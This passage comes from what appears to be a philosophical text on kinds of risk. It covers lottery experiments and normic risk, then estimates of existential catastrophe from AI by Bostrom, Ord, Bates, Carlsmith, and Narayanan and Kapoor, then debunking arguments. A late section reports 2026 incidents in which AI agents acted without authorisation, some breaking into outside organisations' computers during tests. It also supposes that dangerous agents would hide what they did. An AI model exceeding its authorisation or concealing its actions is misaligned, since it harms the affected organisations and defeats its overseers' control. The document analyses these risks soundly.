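Earlier experiments on lotteries provide some evidence that people track more than probability. They were about knowledge and justified belief, so they bear on risk only indirectly. In *Lottery judgments*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018) recruited 500 people online for two surveys and kept 437 sets of answers. Respondents read about Harry, who has a lottery ticket and believes it has lost.

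The first survey varied Harry's reason for believing that his lottery ticket had lost. When he knew only that the odds against him were 14 million to one, respondents judged him justified in 83% of answers. When he had seen the winning numbers on the news, the figure was 96%. It was 89% when he had seen the numbers but then learned that newsreaders get them wrong one time in a million. So respondents trusted the news more than the odds, even when the news was more likely to be wrong.

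The second survey told respondents that Harry had lost, and added a question about whether he knew it. Across the different lotteries, respondents judged his belief justified in 90% of answers, but said that he knew in only 19%. The researchers then compared a raffle with odds of 1 in 10,000 with an imaginary lottery with odds of 1 in 10⁸⁰. The proportion who thought Harry justified was higher for the lottery (97%) than for the raffle (82%), but the proportion who thought he knew did not differ significantly (17% and 14%).

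A story about rigging affected respondents' answers more than longer odds did. Reducing Harry's chance of winning from 1 in 14 million to 1 in 100 million left the share of respondents who attributed knowledge to him at about 16 or 17%. The share rose to 24% when respondents read that the Mafia had rigged the lottery, reducing his chance to the same 1 in 100 million.

Williamson had made a similar claim about lotteries. He thought that nobody should flatly assert that a ticket has lost merely because the odds are against it, however many tickets there are. On his theory, if Harry doesn't know that he has lost, his loss is not part of his evidence, and the probability that he has lost stays just short of 1.

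Ebert and colleagues later suggested a normic explanation. If Harry believes he lost because of the odds but has in fact won, no special explanation is needed, since some ticket had to win. His belief therefore has a low probability of being false but a high normic risk of it. If he relies on the news and it is wrong, somebody must have made a mistake. This explanation fits the answers about knowledge better than the answers about justified belief, which did vary with the odds.

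### One concept or several

Since each account gives an odd result somewhere, Ebert and colleagues considered a pluralist view, on which the probabilistic and normic accounts are both legitimate ways to make the everyday idea of risk precise. They left out the modal account because of the asbestos problem, and Ebert (2026), in a talk also titled *Varieties of Risk*, still found it unsuited to the purposes for which we need an idea of risk.

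Under pluralism about risk, it may not be a mistake for a vivid story to make a danger seem greater without making it more probable, though psychologists have usually treated it as one. An event that is easy to imagine often needs little explaining, so people who judge by ease of imagination may be following normic risk quite well. They could still be wrong to use that standard for the decision in front of them. Ebert and his colleagues distinguished applying a standard badly from using the wrong one, but did not say which standard belongs to which decision.

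O'Sullivan and Mace tried to explain why there are several kinds of risk. They started with what people need the concept for, which they took to be making decisions that avoid bad outcomes when the outcomes are uncertain. They then argued that the concept is about probability in some contexts, closeness in others, and what is normal in others.

Their main example is a healthy woman deciding whether to run a marathon. She is worried about dying of cardiac arrest, which is usually caused by a heart condition the runner didn't know about. She can't use the modal account, because whether her death is a close possibility depends on whether she has such a condition, which she doesn't know. Probabilities are more useful to her. Between 0.6 and 1.9 runners in every 100,000 die suddenly during or just after a marathon. But the rate of cardiac arrest is 0.90 per 100,000 for men and 0.16 for women,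 and it may differ again for people of her age and fitness. She would need statistics and calculations that most people can't manage, and would still know only what happens to people like her. On the normic account, she only has to notice that her death would need explaining, given her good health. O'Sullivan and Mace conclude that normic risk is the core of the concept, and that the other forms develop from it in less typical situations.

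The runner example seems to support the probabilistic view of risk more than O'Sullivan and Mace allow. The runner's death would need explaining whether such deaths happen to one healthy runner in 100,000 or one in 500, but most people would want to know the rate before they signed up. Neither the statistics nor her normic risk would show her whether she has a weak heart, because both are relative to the same incomplete evidence. O'Sullivan and Mace do show that people need a quick way to judge risks for which they have no figures.

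If the content of "risk" does change with context, some people who disagree about whether risk is in the world or in our knowledge may be talking about different things. An engineer who says that a meltdown has a probability of 1 in 20,000 is talking about what the evidence supports. A resident who says that it could easily happen may be talking about how little would have to go wrong, which is a claim about the plant. Both could be right, but to decide whether to keep the reactor running, they would still need to agree on which kind of risk should count.

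## What a real risk of AI catastrophe could be, 2002 to 2026

An engineer can estimate the probability of a meltdown, say 1 in 20,000, from the failure rates of pumps and valves. People who estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, have far less evidence because there is no earlier one to study. Philosophers have still published probabilities for it, and two of them, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, explained what kind of probability they meant.

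### What Bostrom and Ord meant by their numbers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, measured a risk by how many people it threatens, how badly it would affect each of them, and how probable it is. He defined that probability as the best subjective estimate available at the time. He thought it would be a mistake to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. The dangers he listed included a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people. If asked to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked.

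Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible. Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk at the time, because it had some subjective probability given what people knew then. Hansson's reasoning about the grass snake, however, implies that people were uncertain about the atmosphere but faced no risk from it.

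Bostrom allowed for both verdicts by distinguishing an objective sense of "risky" from a subjective one. He wrote that if we don't know whether something is objectively risky, it is risky in the subjective sense, and we have to base our decisions on that sense. He also described the subjective estimate as an estimate of the objective risk factors, so his probabilities are about the world, even though they depend on what the estimator knows.

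He noticed that bets cannot measure these probabilities, because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction. Ramsey's example of the traveller suggests asking people instead how much they would give up to make the catastrophe less likely, but their answers would depend on their values as well as their credences.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He put the risk from "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with ours, at 1 in 10 over the next 100 years. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so he rejected long-run frequencies as an interpretation and chose evidential probability, the credence that humanity should have in light of its best evidence. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts,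 that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. Combined with his 1 in 10 estimate, that implies a risk of roughly 1 in 5 if such AI arrives.

Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise. He thought each had the right order of magnitude but "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an online commentary on the book, found this surprisingly confident for such a subject. It also pointed out that the event being estimated is unclear. "Unaligned AI" might cover only machines that seize power for their own purposes, or it might include obedient machines that make a terrible mistake or serve a tyrant. Two people who both say "1 in 10" may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

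### A risk of 18.8% that is the chance in neither case

It is also unclear what a credence could be a factor of 3 higher or lower *than*. A simplified example helps. Suppose that keeping control of advanced AI is either hard or easy, and nobody knows which. If it is hard, the chance of catastrophe is 90%. If it is easy, the chance is 1%. The evidence supports "hard" to degree 0.2. The probability of catastrophe on that evidence is

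(0.2 × 0.90) + (0.8 × 0.01) = 0.188

A careful forecaster will therefore put the risk at 18.8%, even though the chance of catastrophe is not 18.8% whether control is hard or easy. The figure is like the nurse's 0.01 after she has picked up a vial, which is correct given her evidence but wrong for every vial in the tray.

Suppose engineers later find that control is easy, and somebody says, "The risk was only ever 1%." That is true of the chance, but it doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake, because her figure was about the evidence. She was mistaken only if the evidence at the time supported a probability other than 0.2 that control was hard.

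The example also shows that it matters whether Ord's factor of 3 applies to the probability the evidence supports or to the chance itself. The forecaster might be sure that the evidence supports a probability between 6% and 56%, but she knows that the chance lies outside that range, because learning the truth about control would multiply her figure by nearly 5 or divide it by about 19.

One could divide the cases further, since the 90% might itself be an average over several AI designs, some more dangerous than others. If the world is deterministic and determinism leaves no chances between 0 and 1, the division ends only when every case has a chance of 0 or 1. The forecaster can use her 18.8% without knowing where the division ends, but a realist who calls 90% the real risk has to justify stopping there.

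### Choices that nobody has made yet

The example so far assumes that people can't affect the outcome. But whether an AI catastrophe happens depends partly on decisions that companies and governments are still making. Suppose that, if control is hard, the chance of catastrophe is 90% when companies carry on as planned and 40% when governments first make them prove that their systems are safe. If control is easy, the chance is 1% either way.

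| Policy | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Companies carry on | (0.2 × 0.90) + (0.8 × 0.01) | 18.8% |
| Governments require proof of safety | (0.2 × 0.40) + (0.8 × 0.01) | 8.8% |

An outside forecaster who thinks the two policies equally likely will put the risk at 13.8%. This would be a poor guide for the minister who must choose between them, because it includes a forecast of her own choice. She needs a separate figure for the risk under each policy.

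A reader commenting on the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gave an example of how badly this can go wrong. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to divert it. Someone certain that they would succeed would put the probability of extinction at about 0, and might conclude that nobody needed to act, in which case the asteroid would hit. With asteroids, we can avoid this mistake by asking what would happen if people did nothing. The reader saw no such baseline for AI, because AI is itself something companies build, and making it controllable is part of making it sell. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. That seems too strong, since the minister can compare two policies without knowing what "doing nothing" would mean.

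This means there may not yet be a single chance of catastrophe for a forecaster to discover, though the risk is still not a matter of opinion. The exception is if there is also a chance of the minister choosing each policy. On Lewis's view there could be, and today's chance of catastrophe would then be an average of the chances under the policies she might choose.

### Spreading belief over many levels of risk

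Two cases are too few. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) tried to work out how much belief to give each possible level of risk. Bates used Joseph Carlsmith's model, in which a catastrophe requires all of six steps. For example, people must have strong incentives to build advanced AI, safe AI must be much harder to build than AI that only looks safe, and the AI must gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Carlsmith had estimated the risk by 2070 at about 5% and later raised this to about 10%.

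Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts, and asked for a probability for each of the six steps. A computer then picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Bates treated each result as a world we might be living in. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

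The results are low because a low answer does more than a high one when probabilities multiply. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% cannot bring that back up. Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean of the results, about 1.6%. (To find the geometric mean of n numbers, multiply them and take the nth root.)

But the geometric mean is the wrong average for this purpose. In the hard-or-easy example it is 0.9^0.2 × 0.01^0.8, or about 2.5%. If there were 1,000 planets like ours and control were hard on 200 of them, we should expect catastrophes on 180 of those 200 and on 8 of the other 800. That is 188 catastrophes, while a 2.5% risk would imply only about 25. Someone who used 2.5% to decide how much to spend on precautions would spend far too little.

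Bates's survey has the same feature. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%, which is close to 18.8% only by coincidence. The computer picked the answers independently, so the ordinary average of its 5,000 results should also be about 18.7%. Bates acknowledged that the ordinary average was much higher than 1.6% and warned against relying on any single average. So the simulation changes how the risk is spread out but gives no reason to lower the overall probability.

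Each of the 5,000 "worlds" combines the opinions of up to six people, perhaps one person's optimism about building safe AI with another's pessimism about containing it. The spread of the results therefore measures how much 42 people disagree, and the real chance could lie outside the range of their opinions. Bates's practical advice still holds despite these objections. If we may live in either a low-risk world or a high-risk one, research that could identify the one we live in is worth more than further argument about the average.

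### Three ways to justify a probability

In the essay with the comment about asteroids, Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject estimates of the probability of extinction from AI as a basis for policy. They ask readers to imagine that the two of them had announced an 80% probability of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take the figure seriously without evidence, because a probability is not credible on its own. They think a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

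One way to estimate a risk is inductive, from the frequency of similar past events. Car insurers do this well enough for business, though their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they use. Political events are harder. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented in 2015, but that one could also class it with failed negotiations, countries leaving treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent machine or to lose control of it. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, so AI extinction differs from car accidents in degree.

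Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory of how the event would come about. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a thief that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon, one after another, for a hidden jewel. Asteroid impacts are the closest real example. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the rate of impacts larger than any they have seen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

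For AI, we have nothing comparable to the failure rates that Rasmussen's team had for reactor parts. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain, but their assumptions are shaky, and we could not infer from the answer whether people would lose control of the machine.

Forecasters have to allow for the chance that even a good model is wrong. Bostrom has argued that this doubt often dominates the estimate for improbable disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who allows for it always ends up guessing, because no model can calculate the probability that it is mistaken.

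That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that an estimate still needs evidence when it is called subjective, and that the label only lets the forecaster leave out the explanation.

### The tournament of 2022

Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", who are trained in forecasting and have good records at it, spent several months trying to persuade one another about various risks, including the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

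| Group | A quarter gave less than | Median | A quarter gave more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert thought extinction about eight times as probable as the median superforecaster did. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation that anyone might produce. They also thought a repeat of the tournament might give different figures, so the table is best read as a record of opinion in 2022. They think even less of surveys that merely average many AI researchers' answers, because the respondents may all share the same biases.

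Ramsey and de Finetti would not find this disagreement strange, since consistent people can begin with different credences and may never have enough evidence to make them agree. It is harder to explain on the view of Kaplan and Garrick, who held that rational people with the same information must reach the same probability. The participants had months to share their information, so if Kaplan and Garrick were right, most of them must have misjudged it or kept some of it to themselves. A third possibility is that the evidence doesn't support any one figure.

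Bostrom gives an older example. President Kennedy is said to have once put the probability of nuclear war with the Soviet Union between one in three and even. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design American nuclear strategy, is said to have been certain that a nuclear war would come. Both men were very well informed. The absence of a war since then is evidence against von Neumann's view, but we can learn little from it about whether Kennedy's figure was a good one.

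### Two forecasters and a hundred million events

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to examine whether we can check the forecaster when we cannot check the reasoning. Forecasters F and G each forecast a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so if the true probability is one in a million, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high.

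F is clearly the better forecaster, but the number of forecasts we would need before F had a 95% chance of getting the better score depends on how we score them. We would need about a hundred million from each forecaster with the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result (counted as 1 or 0), would require about a trillion.

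The numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and G's error on those events worsens the score so little that luck on the other 99 obscures the effect. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

This conclusion is too strong, because we don't have to use the total score. We could look only at the events to which G gave 1%. Suppose there are 300 of them, all independent, and each really has a probability of one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% had been right, the probability of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred forecasts of rare events are therefore enough to raise a serious suspicion about G.

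However, their case against relying on track records for AI does not depend on the hundred million. If a forecaster with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe her, because skill at predicting elections is not evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Someone could likewise be well calibrated on 300 rare events, such as bank failures and floods, and still be badly wrong about extinction from AI.

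### What defenders of forecasting can answer

People who oppose putting numbers on the risk still have to say how likely things are. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. A reader commented that the uncertainty applies to their claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about which policies would raise it.

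It is also easier to see when someone's views conflict if they are stated in numbers rather than in words like "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying". Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million. She thinks there is a 1% probability that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a country's power grid for a day, and she says she would raise her extinction figure to 1 in 1,000 if this happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because they imply that the probability of such an attack followed by extinction is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her figure for extinction from AI by any route.

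Forecasts can also be useful for unusual events. On the forecasting website Metaculus, users' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022. The invasion began on 24 February. But they could watch troops gather at the border and compare the situation with earlier invasions, so their success doesn't show that people can forecast extinction.

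Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people communicate clearly with numbers in any case. Lina Khan, then head of the American Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have reserved the word for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They think that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, and that policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. That may be so, but we know how far Khan was from them only because she gave a number as well as calling herself a techno-optimist.

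### No risk, no number, or no number fit for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't show that there is no risk, which is the most extreme of three conclusions someone might draw from it. A missing reference class is a gap in our records, and the tenant above the gas leak was in danger even though nobody had a record of the leak. They don't draw this conclusion either, since they want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of possible risks.

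A second conclusion, which they don't draw, is that no number is correct. Their thought experiment assumes there are true probabilities for F to know. They say they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events, and that better justified estimates of AI risk may one day be possible. But someone could accept their criticisms and go further. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes a way to do this, which represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. One action is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution in the set.

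We can still use this rule to make some decisions. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a precaution would halve its probability. The precaution is worth 1.9 units at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and 15 units at the experts' median of 3%. If our set of probabilities runs from 0.38% to 3%, we should take the precaution if it costs 1 unit and refuse it if it costs 20. The rule doesn't settle whether to take it if it costs 10.

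The result is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice, but they would extend the range down to negligible risks, because they want policies that do more good than harm even then. At a risk of zero, the precaution prevents no catastrophe, so it would have to be justified by another benefit, such as preventing ordinary fraud. A sceptic and a worried expert can therefore both reject single numbers and still disagree about policy, because they disagree about where the range begins.

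Their conclusion is the third, that no available number is fit for public policy. Their reasons are the weakness of the estimates and the principle that, in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who limits the release of AI models owes people an explanation, whereas someone who tips a horse for the Kentucky Derby does not. On this principle, a credence could be sensible and still be unfit for use in a law.

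Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is less obvious when an activity endangers people who never agreed to it. Someone living near a reactor could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe, and nobody would think she lost her claim to protection by doing so. If reasonable people may reject both "the risk is 3%" and "the risk is negligible", a government can't use the principle to decide which of them to act on.

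Ord thought the exact number mattered less than people suppose. He wrote that a sceptic who said 1 in 100 would not be so far from his own 1 in 10, because it would not take much evidence to move a person from one to the other. By Bayes' theorem, going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 requires evidence that is 11 times as probable when the catastrophe is coming as when it is not. He also thought the risk would be a global priority at either figure. His reasoning applies to disagreements of a factor of 10, but not to the view that the risk could be a thousand times lower.

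### How the incidents of 2026 could move an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about extinction from AI. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had acted without authorisation, in some cases breaking into outside organisations' computers during tests.

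Nobody can derive a probability of extinction from such events, but the events may be evidence about whether AI is hard to control, and people can disagree about what they show. The table uses invented probabilities to show three ways someone who began with 18.8% might respond.

| View of the incidents | Probability of them if control is hard | Probability of them if control is easy | New credence in "hard" | New risk |
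|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that ignore limits are a sign that control is hard | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% | 31% |
| Careless testing would lead to such incidents either way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 18.8% |
| Really dangerous agents would have hidden what they did | 0.3 | 0.6 | 11% | 11% |

For the first view, the probability that control is hard becomes (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 1/3, and the new risk is (1/3 × 0.90) + (2/3 × 0.01), or about 31%. The incidents have changed only how much weight each case gets, and the chance of catastrophe is still 90% if control is hard and 1% if it is easy.

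The incidents could also change the world, by frightening people into taking more care. For example, companies might respond with stricter safeguards that reduce the chance of catastrophe, if control is hard, from 90% to 50%. Someone who takes the first view should then put the risk at (1/3 × 0.50) + (2/3 × 0.01), or about 17%. That is lower than her estimate of 18.8% before the incidents, although she is now more confident that control is hard. A newspaper that reported only the fall in her estimate would leave out both the new evidence that control is hard and the stricter safeguards.

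The figures in the middle columns are judgements too, so a sceptic can ask where they came from. But they are about how AI agents behave, which, unlike extinction, researchers can study in experiments. The incidents are evidence about only some of the steps to a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company's computers has shown that it can exceed its instructions, but not that it could overpower humanity.

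### What "real" would mean on each account

When someone asks whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is real, each account of risk turns this into a different question.

| Account | What would make the risk real | Answer in the hard-or-easy example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective chance | The world has some chance of ending up in a catastrophe | 90% or 1%, and nobody knows which |
| Credence | Someone believes in a catastrophe to a degree above zero | 18.8% for the forecaster, and other figures for other people |
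| Evidential probability | The evidence supports a catastrophe to some degree | 18.8%, even if everyone ignores the evidence |
| Pritchard's modal account | Little would have to be different for a catastrophe to happen | It depends on how close a catastrophe is, which the percentages do not tell us |
| The normic account | On the evidence, a catastrophe would need little special explanation | It depends on what would need explaining, which the percentages do not tell us either |
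| Rosa's definition | Something that people value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain | The risk is real but has no size |
| Mitchell Dean's constructivism | People have put the danger into a form that they can calculate and govern | There was no risk until someone made the calculation |

Bostrom's list of dangers and Ord's figures are both about the third row. Their critics are often talking about another row. A person who says that the risk isn't real may mean that control is easy, that the arguments for worrying are weak, or that forecasters have made the numbers up. An engineer could answer the first complaint by testing AI systems, but answering the second requires examining the arguments more closely. The third could be correct even if the chance of catastrophe were 90%.

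The accounts differ on whether there was ever a risk of the atmosphere catching fire. On Pritchard's account, as on the objective one, there was none, because the air could catch fire only under different laws of physics, and a world with those laws would be very unlike ours. Depending on which account is right, the physicists who settled the question either removed a small risk or discovered that it had never existed.

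## What debunking the origins of a risk belief can change, 2006 to 2026

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief lacks support because its causes are unconnected with its truth. People who doubt a risk sometimes argue this way. They ask why anyone came to believe in it, and suggest that the believers may have something to sell or may talk only to one another. The physicists who wondered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere instead settled the question by calculating.

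Debunking arguments are very old. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, begins with the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who thought people give their gods human bodies only because they have human bodies themselves. He said that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. Egeland gives the later example of Freud, who traced belief in God to wishful thinking and concluded that the belief was irrational.

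### How a debunking argument works

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examined the premises these arguments need. In outline, they run as follows:

1. A certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth, so it would tend to produce the belief whether or not the belief was true.
3. Therefore the belief is unjustified.

Much of the recent discussion is about values. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued that evolution has enormously influenced what people value. We care about our children, for example, at least partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. She then put a dilemma to realists about value, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. If evolution had no connection with the truth about value, our values could be mostly correct only by a remarkable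 coincidence. Street compared this to setting sail for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. If evolution did lead us towards the truth, the realist has to explain how, but biologists can already explain our attitudes by their usefulness for survival. Street thought we should give up realism about value, which doesn't require us to stop valuing things.

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, puts the challenge bluntly: you believe what you do just because you evolved to, so you aren't justified in believing it. The word "just" matters because every belief has causes. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with a harmless case in which he believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. That memory both explains his belief and is a good reason for it. To debunk the belief, someone would have to show that the memory had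 no connection with the baby's sex.

Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, lists many other targets of such arguments, including beliefs about colour, mathematics, time and chance. De Finetti's theorem about exchangeable tests could support such an argument about chance, because it explains an engineer's belief in a pump's true probability of failing without supposing that the pump has one. A realist can reply that the theorem explains only how the engineer reasons. It doesn't explain why radium atoms decay at such a steady rate, whereas a theory of chance does.

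### Undercutting a belief and showing that it is false

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who discovers that their belief came from such a pill, and who has no other evidence for it, should stop relying on it until they have looked it up. Napoleon did lose, however, and learning about the pill gives no evidence that he didn't. It undercuts the belief, meaning that it only removes the support for it. Documents showing that Napoleon had won would be evidence that the belief is false.

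Someone who inferred from the pill that Napoleon had won would commit the genetic fallacy, which Srinivasan defines as the mistake of supposing that a belief's origin generally settles whether it is true. According to Srinivasan, Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen coined the term in 1934. Even if Xenophanes was right about why the Greeks gave their gods human bodies, the gods might still have human bodies. Shrader-Frechette used the term more broadly, to include calling a belief unjustified merely because of its origin.

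In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach warned against confusing how someone discovered a theory with whether it is justified. He was writing in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin, and the Nazis had condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. Srinivasan thinks this was probably why he drew the distinction.

But origins matter when we believe something because a source said it. Srinivasan allows that a belief would have to be true if it came from an all-knowing god who never lies, and false if the god always lies. Human sources are less consistent, so we need to know how much more likely they are to say something when it is true than when it is false.

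### A warning about a dam

Suppose people in a village give a 5% probability to the dam above them having a serious fault. An engineer then warns them that it does. They think she would give this warning with probability 0.6 if there were a fault and 0.2 if there were none, so the warning is three times as likely if the danger is real. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault rises to

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.136

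Then they learn that she sells concrete for repairing dams and gives every village the same warning. She would have warned them whatever the condition of their dam, so the warning is no evidence about it, and the probability goes back to 5%. It doesn't go to zero, because the villagers still have the reason to worry that they had before they met her.

Suppose also that a faulty dam has a 10% chance of collapsing this year, and a sound one almost none.

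| What the villagers know | Probability of a fault | Probability of a collapse this year | Chance of a collapse this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond their original evidence | 5% | 0.5% | 10% or almost 0 |
| The engineer has warned them | 13.6% | 1.4% | 10% or almost 0 |
| She would have warned them anyway | 5% | 0.5% | 10% or almost 0 |

The chance in the last column is whichever of the two figures fits the dam. It is the same in every row because neither the warning nor the news about the engineer changed the dam.

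Often we only suspect a bias. If the villagers think the engineer is as likely to be honest as to warn everyone, the probability of a warning is 0.8 with a fault and 0.6 without one. The probability of a fault given her warning is then about 6.6%, so they discount most of the warning but not all of it.

The villagers would need evidence that the dam is sound to lower their probability of a fault below 5%. Suppose she spent two years searching for cracks to show to customers and found none, and such a search would have found cracks in half of all faulty dams. The probability of a fault then falls to about 2.6% because the search found nothing. Her greed matters only because it makes the villagers confident that she searched hard.

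Origins also matter when we count warnings. Suppose four engineers are each three times as likely to warn of a fault if there is one as if there is not. If all four reached their conclusions independently, their warnings would raise the probability of a fault from 5% to 81%. If three of them were repeating the fourth, it would rise only to 13.6%, the same as after one warning. Public warnings about AI raise the same problem. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI, mentions a speech to the European Parliament that echoed the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". The speech shows that the warning had influence, but it would be further evidence of the danger only if the speaker had investigated it independently.

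### Arguments that anyone can check

Suppose the engineer's report also says that the water seeping out below the dam has turned cloudy, which can mean that the dam is wearing away inside. The villagers walk down and see the cloudy water for themselves. If 25% of faulty dams have it and only 5% of sound ones do, the probability of a fault rises from 5% to 20.8%. Learning about her concrete business should not reduce this figure, because the villagers no longer rely on her word. (They also shouldn't treble the odds for her warning if she based it on the same water.)

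Discovering that an author had bad motives generally doesn't undermine an argument that people can check for themselves, but the author may have chosen which facts to show. Suppose the engineer ran 20 independent tests, each of which has a 5% probability of a bad result on a sound dam and 25% on a faulty one. She reports one bad result and doesn't mention the other tests. A sound dam has about a 64% probability of producing at least one bad result in 20 tests, so her report raises the probability of a fault only to about 7.6%. The water is still cloudy, but because she selected that result, it is much weaker evidence of a fault.

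The villagers can deal with this by asking for the other 19 results. They can't deal with it by rejecting everything the engineer says.

### Whether forecasters select themselves

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* includes a debunking argument about forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has the means to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, and they also suspect that the published estimates are too high. They argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues reinforce this belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do great harm. They add that a high estimate has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause, and that people who already worry about extinction may be more inclined to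 take up forecasting.

An invented example shows how strong this selection effect could be. Of 1,000 people who have considered the question, 900 put the risk at 1% and 100 put it at 20%, so the average is 2.9%. Ten of the less worried people and 30 of the more worried ones become forecasters. A survey of these 40 gives an average of about 15%, although nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly. Correcting for the selection brings the figure back to 2.9%, but that is only the average opinion of the original 1,000.

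People may also join a field because they have looked at the evidence. Most volcanologists think volcanoes are dangerous, and nobody discounts their opinion on the grounds that people who find volcanoes harmless study something else. We have to assess the evidence ourselves to know which kind of selection has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about self-selection therefore depends on their other claim, that forecasters of extinction have little evidence to go on. The selection matters a lot if they are right about that, but it may be no worse than the selection of volcanologists if they are wrong.

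Selection could also work in the opposite direction. A person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to spend her career making it more powerful, so surveys of AI researchers might leave out some of the most worried people. The 2022 tournament also fits poorly with the claim about forecasters, because its superforecasters gave much lower figures than the AI experts did. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even the lower figures may be vast overestimates. But nobody has measured how strong the selection is, so we don't know how much to subtract from the estimates.

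Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules bias forecasts upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They infer that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end. In a footnote they say, more exactly, that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, whereas the median might be closer to what we ordinarily call a belief. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% credence to the chance being 0.01% and 10% to its being 10%. The median is 0.01% and the mean is about 1%. Reporting the mean doesn't look like a bias, because the mean is also her credence that the event will happen, for the same reason that the ordinary average was the right one for Bates's survey.

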